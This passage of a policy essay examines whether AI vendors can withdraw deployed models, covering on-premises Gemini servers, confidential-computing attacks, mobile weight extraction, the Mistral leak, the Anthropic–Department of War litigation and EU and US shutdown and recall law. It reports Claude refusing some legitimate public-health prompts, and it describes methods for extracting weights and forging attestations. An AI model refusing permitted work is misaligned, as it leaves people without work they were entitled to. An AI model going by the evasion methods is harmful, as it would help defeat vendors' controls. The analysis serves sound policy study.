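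According to Driggers, tampering also shuts the server down and leaves a marker on it, and the server then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A new version of Gemini arrives over a brief private connection. If the site allows no connection, Cirrascale takes the server away, erases it and brings another. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) repeats the main claims, also relying on Cirrascale for them. Neither article reports an independent test.

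If Driggers is right, swapping the server is an unusually good way to withdraw a model, because the vendor gets the old machine back and doesn't have to trust a certificate of deletion. But the customer has to hand the machine over, and a customer with a backup generator could keep it running instead.

Driggers's account leaves unclear what happens to Gemini when an air-gapped server loses power or restarts, as every server eventually does. The server can't download the model again. If an encrypted copy and its key remain on the server, switching it off doesn't remove the model. Otherwise, the customer has no model until somebody comes to reload it. Buyers should ask which is the case, because the answer also determines how long a customer could keep Gemini against Google's wishes.

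Other developers are starting to follow. *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reports that SpaceXAI will offer its latest models on Dell servers in customers' buildings, with Nvidia's confidential computing protecting the weights.

### When the key is already on site

A machine at an air-gapped site can't reach the vendor's key server when it starts, so the vendor has to either leave the key on site, locked to the chip, or send someone with it at every restart. Most customers would insist on keeping the key on site, and a vendor that agrees can no longer withhold it at a later restart.

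The site can still check the machine's attestation locally, but if the customer runs the verifier and the key server as well as the machine, the customer is only checking itself. The vendor could install its own locked device to check the machine instead, but that device wouldn't account for anything discovered after delivery. An online key server could start rejecting a chip the same day researchers found a flaw in it.

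The table shows what happens when a vendor decides to withdraw a copy that has no expiry date and whose holder does not try to break the protection.

| Protection | Machine online | Machine offline, with the key on site |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | The copy keeps working | The copy keeps working |
| Key tied to one device | The copy keeps working, but only on that device | The same |
| Confidential computing, key released at each start | The copy stops at the next restart | The copy keeps working, even after a restart |
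| Confidential computing with a heartbeat | The copy stops once the permitted gap has passed (30 minutes for Gemini) | Not available, because the heartbeat needs a connection |

An isolated copy therefore needs an expiry date as well as encryption. The date replaces the missing key server, and confidential computing protects the software that checks it.

### Unprotected models on phones

Apps on consumer devices often leave their models unprotected. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues (2021) in which 41 per cent of apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. Of the apps that did, 66 per cent had models that could still be extracted. By these figures, someone could have copied the models from about four in five of the apps.

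An extracted file is useful only if it runs. *NeuroDeX* also describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically takes models out of mobile apps and reuses the apps' own code to run them. It worked for nearly 83 per cent of the models. These studies mostly concern small models built for one task, such as recognising a face, so the figures may not apply to the language models now on phones.

Apple's own models are not much better protected, at least the smaller ones. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files and packages from Apple's systems, found readable weights in 368 of them, and recognised no encryption in any. On a test iPhone, changing 16 bytes of one small model changed its prediction for seven of eight inputs, so a holder may be able to alter a model as well as copy it.

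The readable weights came to about 390 megabytes. Apple's 3-billion-parameter language model would take up around 750 megabytes even at two bits per weight, so it can't have been among them. Apple may well guard that model more carefully.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the research on attacking and protecting models on phones. They list four defences: disguising the model's structure, requiring authorisation to run it, placing it in protected hardware, and adding a watermark that helps prove where a copy came from. They judge that each gives only partial protection and makes the model slower or less convenient to use. They also criticise the research on attacks, much of which assumes that the attacker already has considerable access or knowledge.

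An owner who only wants to keep an old model on a phone can refuse updates, which is easier than extracting the model. Extraction matters mainly when someone wants to move the model to other machines or publish it. The vendor can then replace the original through an update, but not the copies.

### Physical attacks on protected servers

Confidential computing is a much stronger defence, but researchers have broken it too. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. The attackers needed physical access to the server and considerable expertise, but the equipment cost only about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the others.

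TEE.fail was the most worrying for model vendors, because it worked on servers with current memory chips and recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, so that a vendor's key server would release the model's decryption key to it. TEE.fail also showed that this could undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which relies on the processor's.

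Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. This is a fair answer for a public cloud, where the cloud company guards the building and the customer mainly wants protection from other customers and dishonest staff. It is little help to a vendor whose model runs in the customer's own data centre, because the vendor may need protection from the customer, who guards the building.

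None of the three attacks was carried out on Google's Gemini server, whose tamper detection might make such an attack harder. But Gemini depends on Intel's attestation, so Google has to take the threat seriously.

GPU memory is another possible weakness. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but that its successor, the B100, does, though they could not test a B100. Jain and colleagues disagree, writing that Nvidia's protection controls who can read the memory on both generations but does not encrypt the contents, so someone with physical access could still recover the weights. Google now offers Gemini Flash models in preview on Blackwell, the B100's generation, according to Sambi (2026) in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. Nvidia could help its customers by stating publicly whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory.

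Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that they are hard to reassemble from a stolen snapshot. They aim to make theft harder and don't promise secrecy. Their method assumes that the vendor controls the operating system and the software running the model. A customer running a licensed model on its own servers controls both, so the method wouldn't stop that customer from keeping a copy.

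### The Mistral leak

The best-known leak of a customer's copy involved no sophisticated attack. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model, which Mistral had not published.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that the file came from Mistral and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained quickly from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

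Mistral made little effort to get the model back. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral. This was probably the right response, as people had already downloaded the file and a legal campaign would have drawn more attention to it. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise its model but could not stop anyone from running it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed theft of model weights was known, but the report presumably did not count the leak of Mistral's model by someone who had received it legitimately. The distinction makes no difference for withdrawal, because Mistral lost control of the model either way.

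### Ordinary companies and determined holders

An ordinary company has little reason to keep a secret copy, or to turn back its clocks to evade an expiry date. It would risk being found out and could lose its supply of newer models, and it would gain only the use of an old model that nobody maintains.

Forgotten backups and individual employees are a bigger risk, and even modest protection helps against them. If Mistral's early customer had received an encrypted file tied to its own server, the employee could not have leaked the model just by posting the file. Someone would first have had to extract the weights from memory, which is hard to do by accident or out of enthusiasm.

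The risk also grows with the number of customers, because one published copy is enough to end the vendor's control. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor supplies 100 companies and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of an employee leaking the model. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 63 per cent. If better protection cut each company's risk to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A vendor can therefore face a high risk of a leak even if the typical customer is honest.

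A determined holder with its own engineers is harder to stop, because it has unlimited time with the machine and can buy spare servers to practise on. It may not need to extract the weights if the model can run offline without an expiry date. Confidential computing would make copying slower and riskier, and a failed attempt might destroy the only copy on site. But a vendor that hands a machine to a government's military or intelligence service should assume that the government could keep a working copy if it wanted one badly enough.

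## An isolated deployment examined in court: Claude on US military networks

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War argued in two federal courts over how much control the company kept over Claude once it was running on military networks. The Department feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off or change it mid-operation, whereas vendors usually worry that a government will keep using a model after they want it withdrawn.

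The court records are in some ways better evidence than a vendor's product page, because each side's lawyers looked for mistakes in the other's account. But the judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, and they examined what Anthropic could technically do only as far as that question required.

### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

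That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

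On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

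Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and Washington. It needed two cases because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the Washington case.

### What Anthropic could do to a running model

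The Department based its designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

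Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector replied in declarations that the company hands the model to the Department or a prime contractor and then has no access to it or to what people ask it. The delivered model is static, so it can't degrade or change on its own.

The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but in his declaration of 24 March he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

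When the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin therefore treated Anthropic's account as undisputed, which is a weaker standard than an independent inspection. The account is still probably right, because the Department held the systems itself and had told the court about an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. If the audit had found a hidden channel to Anthropic, the government would have had every reason to mention it.

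Claude was isolated from Anthropic, but cloud companies and the Department ran the systems, so they could stop the model at any time.

If Anthropic had wanted to withdraw Claude during the dispute, the copies already in place would presumably have kept working for as long as the Department wanted them. The California court describes no expiry date or licence check that would have stopped them. Refusing new copies was the only one of the six acts of withdrawal that Anthropic could perform by itself.

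### Supplying the next model

When Anthropic supplies a replacement for Claude on a military system, the cloud companies and the Department test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. They compare its responses with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback. The Department decides when to put the new model into use.

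The model can therefore be replaced only if Anthropic agrees to supply a new one and the Department agrees to install it. If Anthropic trained a corrected model because the current one was dangerous, the dangerous one would keep running until the Department had finished testing the replacement and decided to switch.

The government later argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a new model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Such a change would work without any connection to Anthropic, as an expiry date does, but the customer would not know about the change.

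The Department's tests would probably catch a model that often refused military work. They would be less likely to catch a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, because testers can try only a limited number of prompts. But the government gave the California court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Department's terms.

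### Refusals trained into Claude

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied partly on limits built into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

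The California court describes one such incident from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. A model that avoids helping with biological weapons may well be too cautious about ordinary questions on disease. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem. The incident is good evidence that built-in limits can obstruct legitimate government work, but weaker evidence about the models Anthropic had adapted for the military.

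The majority also cited a disagreement over a military operation abroad, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

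Anthropic suggested that this had been a misunderstanding. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Anthropic couldn't reach the model, so during the operation it could at most have complained to Palantir or the Department. The episode may bear on Anthropic's willingness to interfere, but it isn't evidence that the company was able to.

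Claude's built-in limits also differ from the two bans in Anthropic's usage policy. Training can teach a model to refuse prompts that look dangerous, but whether a customer has broken a ban on mass surveillance depends on facts that may not appear in the prompt, such as whose phone records the model is sorting and how many other people's records the customer has collected. The Department could therefore have broken the policy without Claude refusing anything. Conversely, Claude refused prompts at the public health agency although nobody accused the agency of misuse.

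The limits built into the model are Anthropic's only control that works inside the Department's systems without anyone's cooperation. But Anthropic has to choose them before delivery, and the Department can find many of them in testing and reject the model.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts were applying different definitions of a supply chain risk.

| | California case | Washington case |
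|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
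| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Lin read the first statute as aimed at covert acts and hacking, and found that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. She also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with his claim that the company was an unacceptable threat.

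The majority in Washington read the second statute much more broadly. According to CCIA, Katsas and Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. They also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Bot Mutiny quotes them as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both rulings on the meaning of supply chain risk can stand.

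The courts also took different views of future models. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), saying it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one the Department would need three months later, because AI would be totally different by then. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin, by contrast, found nothing urgent about future models, because the Department decides whether to install them.

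Katsas was right that a customer can depend on its supplier even when the supplier can't touch the copy in use. If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, Claude would keep working on the Department's networks but would fall behind newer systems. This kind of withdrawal is slow, because it takes effect only once the customer is no longer content with an ageing model. It is also weak against a customer with alternatives, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors to choose from.

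Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

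Henderson's reading fits Anthropic's conduct better, since the company had openly stated its limits for two years. During that time, the Department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But the majority could point to the words "any person", which are broader than "an adversary".

The majority's reading could discourage other vendors from keeping any power to withdraw their models. If trained refusals count as manipulating a product to deny its function, an expiry date would seem to count even more clearly, because its purpose is to stop the product working. The customer's agreement to the date might not protect the vendor, since the Department's contractors had also agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argued for much the same result. It said that a vendor's ability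 to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that he skipped the advance notice Congress required.

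The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the full court could rehear the case and still side with the government. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

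### A contract the vendor couldn't enforce

Anthropic's two bans applied to the Department only through contracts, but the company had considered exceptions. Michael declared that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get permission for a use that crossed a red line. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin noted that Anthropic was offering to relax its policy, and found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operational decisions.

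The Department could have gone ahead without calling Anthropic, because the company's permission would not have unlocked anything. Michael's objection is still understandable, since no commander wants to call a software company during an attack.

The bans evidently still mattered to the Department, which spent months trying to remove them. Government lawyers are reluctant to approve a breach of contract, and a contractor that supplies Claude to the military has its own agreement with Anthropic to protect. A contractual limit can therefore restrain a customer that generally keeps its agreements, even if the vendor cannot enforce the limit technically, but it would do little to stop an official prepared to break the contract in secret.

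### The Department's removal order

The Department then began to withdraw Claude itself. Its removal order of 5 March, which also covered its contractors, set a 180-day period that ended on 1 September.

Some civilian agencies had moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude at once. The General Services Administration announced that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. The Treasury no longer had them by the end of the following week. An agency can block access to a model very quickly if it can manage without it.

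The Department probably needed longer because it and its contractors had built Claude into other systems and had to find replacements. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Amodei had already offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department accused Anthropic of being ready to cut it off suddenly, but Hegseth, Trump and Amodei were all planning for a gradual withdrawal.

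It was unclear what contractors had to remove. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that included work done with Claude's help. A company can delete the model from its servers in a day, but the code Claude wrote for it may be spread through dozens of products. Whether that code must also be removed depends on whether the customer is worried about the model itself or about everything made with its help.

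The two courts then ruled differently. On 26 March Lin suspended the designation under the military statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, but left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that this designation still barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The Department could therefore continue removing Claude.

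It is doubtful that the Department finished removing Claude by 1 September. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history written in November, records that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and "began removing" Claude. The cancellation is hard to reconcile with the government's argument to Lin, later in the California case, that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, even though the agency is part of the Department.

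Contractors were still deciding what to do in the autumn. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The removal had clearly started but seems to have been uneven.

Lin also noted that the Department could have removed Claude with Anthropic's help under its ordinary purchasing rules. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of the model. Neither court doubted that the Department was free to stop using Claude.

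### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei criticised the agreement in an internal memo of 27 February, which the news site The Information later published. According to the California court, he wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", and that much of their public messaging was "straight up lies".

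Amodei was writing for his own staff about a rival that was gaining from Anthropic's loss, so his description warrants some caution. The memo is in the court record because the government used it to argue that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin's order contains no reply from OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in the Washington case in a personal capacity.

The safety layer may give OpenAI lasting control, depending on who runs it. The order doesn't specify who does, or whether the agreement limits OpenAI's models to the cloud. If OpenAI runs the layer on servers it can reach, it could tighten a filter or cut off access after delivery, which is far more than Anthropic could do. If the layer is software inside the Department's own systems, OpenAI may have no more control over it than Anthropic had over Claude Gov's monitoring tool.

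To reach its models, OpenAI would need a right to enter the part of the cloud where they run, and the Department would have to allow it. Limiting the models to the cloud would not be enough by itself, because cloud companies also helped run Claude for the Department and Anthropic still couldn't reach it.

A safety layer that OpenAI could really control would also expose the company to the problem Henderson described. OpenAI could then deny the Department some of the model's functions during an operation, and under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the Department could treat that ability as a supply chain risk.

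## Legal rights and duties to withdraw

The procurement statute that the Department used against Anthropic can penalise a vendor for being able to cut off its model. Product-safety law in the European Union (EU), by contrast, requires companies to withdraw faulty systems, and it works best when the companies can still access those systems.

### The EU's duty to correct or recall

The EU's AI Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies once deployers, the organisations using the system, have it, and covers any measure that aims to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. IBM has therefore withdrawn its old models in the Act's sense, though customers still run them, and would need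 a recall to stop those copies.

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

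Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on what it is for. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. A general language model on a bank's server is not high-risk in itself, but if the bank builds a credit-scoring system around it, the bank becomes the provider of that system. The duty then falls on the bank, which can switch the system off. The bank must also have a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply.

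None of this applies yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Commission's power to request the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
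| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to correct or recall high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, many older systems will be exempt from the duty. If a provider lawfully markets one unit of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't cover that type of system until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An isolated copy in a private company could therefore stay exempt permanently, even though it is harder to correct than a connected copy, which would come under the duty if it received a major update.

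Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a category that includes most large language models. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the request goes to the provider, not to its customers, and the Act defines recall only for AI systems, not for models. Mistral, for instance, might be unable to recall every copy on its customers' servers. It is unclear whether the Commission would fine a provider if copies were still running after it had done everything it could.

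The new ban on sexual images takes more account of how a company distributes its system. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. The European Union says that what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. It expects more monitoring of misuse from providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a website.

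A company hosting an image generator might therefore have to block abusive accounts, while one that had published the weights might only have to offer a corrected version. This is a sensible way to write the duty, but it means a company that has given up control has to do less. Regulators can compensate by expecting stronger safeguards before release from companies that won't be able to correct the system afterwards.

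### Recalling a copy behind an air gap

Suppose a provider starts selling a new recruitment system in 2028, and a large employer runs it on air-gapped servers. The provider then discovers that the system wrongly rejects older applicants. It can stop selling the system, tell the employer to switch it off, and offer a corrected version for the employer's staff to bring in on physical media. It can also sue or, if the contract allows, refuse to renew the licence. None of these steps stops the employer's copy that day unless the employer cooperates.

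The provider may still have complied with Article 20. The Act defines a recall by what it aims to achieve, so a clear instruction to stop using the system, backed by any measures the contract allows, arguably counts as one even if the employer ignores it. The Act does not expressly require providers to build in a remote off switch or an expiry date.

It does require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them on the spot, with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator if they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow its instructions. These rules fit an air-gapped site much better than Article 20 does, because they apply to the people on site. They take effect on the same delayed dates.

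If the employer refuses to stop using the system, the provider's best option is to involve the national regulator, which the provider has to inform about a risk anyway. The regulator can order the employer directly to take the system out of use.

Under the recent amendments, the EU's AI Office directly supervises most companies that make both a model and the system built on it. It can order them to correct or recall a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover until they comply. National regulators still supervise customers that only use the system. A full recall of Gemini from a company's air-gapped server might therefore require the AI Office to deal with Google and a national authority to deal with the customer.

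The EU AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry could keep a faulty model on an isolated network without breaching the Act.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from training certain AI models until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive retrained versions. Developers would also have had to publish the conditions under which they would use a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

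A full shutdown meant stopping the model, its training and all its copies and modified versions, but only those "controlled by a developer". The bill did not define control. Google would probably have had to be able to stop Gemini on a connected server, since those copies shut down when they lose contact with Google. The duty would probably not have covered a model that a customer ran under licence on its own isolated server. It is less clear whether it would have covered Claude in an AWS AI Factory, because Anthropic has to ask AWS to stop it.

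Limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled made it realistic, but it also let a developer narrow the duty by handing more copies to others. Other parts of the bill would have discouraged this by barring the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, whoever ran the copies.

The bill would also have required companies that run very large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The duty applied only to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which takes roughly 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how one counts operations. It would therefore have covered big cloud data centres but hardly any on-premises systems. The server Google specifies for Gemini, for example, has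 eight chips of a similar kind.

A developer's duties would also not have applied where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. For example, if a Pentagon contract had barred a developer from accessing its model, the contract would have prevailed.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024, but he did not object to the shutdown duty. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

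The law California passed a year later relies on disclosure. In the text given in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. These duties don't require developers to be able to shut a model down. But a developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover how it responds to serious incidents. If it committed in that framework to keeping a means of withdrawing customers' copies, it would be legally required to do so.

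New York came closer to restricting dangerous models directly. As first signed, its law banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The ban covered the decision to release a model, not what happens to copies afterwards. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's.

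Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules as the main additions, and doesn't include a shutdown duty among them.

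Montana considered, then dropped, the rule best suited to isolated copies. An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The duty fell on the organisation running the system, so it would have worked without any connection to the vendor. Legislators removed it before the bill passed, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes, and kept only a requirement for a risk management policy, which does not ensure that a power station, for example, can run without its AI.

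### Liability for products that can still be updated

A vendor that keeps the ability to correct its model may take on more liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, and applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer for injuries, or for damage to private property or data, without proving negligence. Companies can't claim under the directive, so a bank with a faulty model would have to rely on its contract.

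Under the Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates or upgrades, either itself or through another company. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

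Control also affects a defence based on scientific knowledge. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product.

Suppose a vendor sells a health app with its own on-device model in January 2027. In June, researchers use a new technique to discover that certain questions make the model recommend dangerous doses of a common medicine. In August, someone follows its advice and falls ill. The vendor might be able to argue that the flaw was undiscoverable while the app was in its control if it had given up all means of updating the app in January. That argument would probably fail if the vendor could still send updates in August.

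This gives vendors only a weak reason to give up control. A flaw trained into the weights exists on the day of delivery, so a vendor that could have found it with better testing is liable whether or not it keeps control. A court might also find a health app defective because nobody can correct it. From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require security updates for most products with digital elements.

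Control under the Directive is not quite the same as the power to withdraw a product. A vendor that can release new versions for an air-gapped customer may well be able to "supply" updates, and so have control, even though it can't install them or stop the old copy. Under the preamble, a vendor should not be liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. A vendor should therefore keep proof of when it offered a correction and what warning it gave. The definition doesn't mention the ability to disable a product, so a copy with an expiry date and no updates might be outside the manufacturer's control in law, even though it will eventually stop.

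### Revlon and electronic self-help

There is more American law on whether a vendor may switch off a customer's software without going to court, a practice lawyers call electronic self-help. The best-known dispute was between the cosmetics company Revlon and Logisticon, which had supplied its warehouse software. By October 1990 Revlon was dissatisfied with the software and withholding payment. Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software.

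Two of Revlon's distribution centres stopped work for about three days, which Revlon estimated delayed around $20 million of deliveries. Logisticon described its action as repossessing its property. Revlon sued in California, but the companies settled, so no court decided who was right.

Logisticon had a legitimate complaint if Revlon owed it money, but the harm to Revlon was out of proportion to the unpaid bill. A vendor that can disable a customer's software remotely can force the customer to pay even when the customer has a good reason not to.

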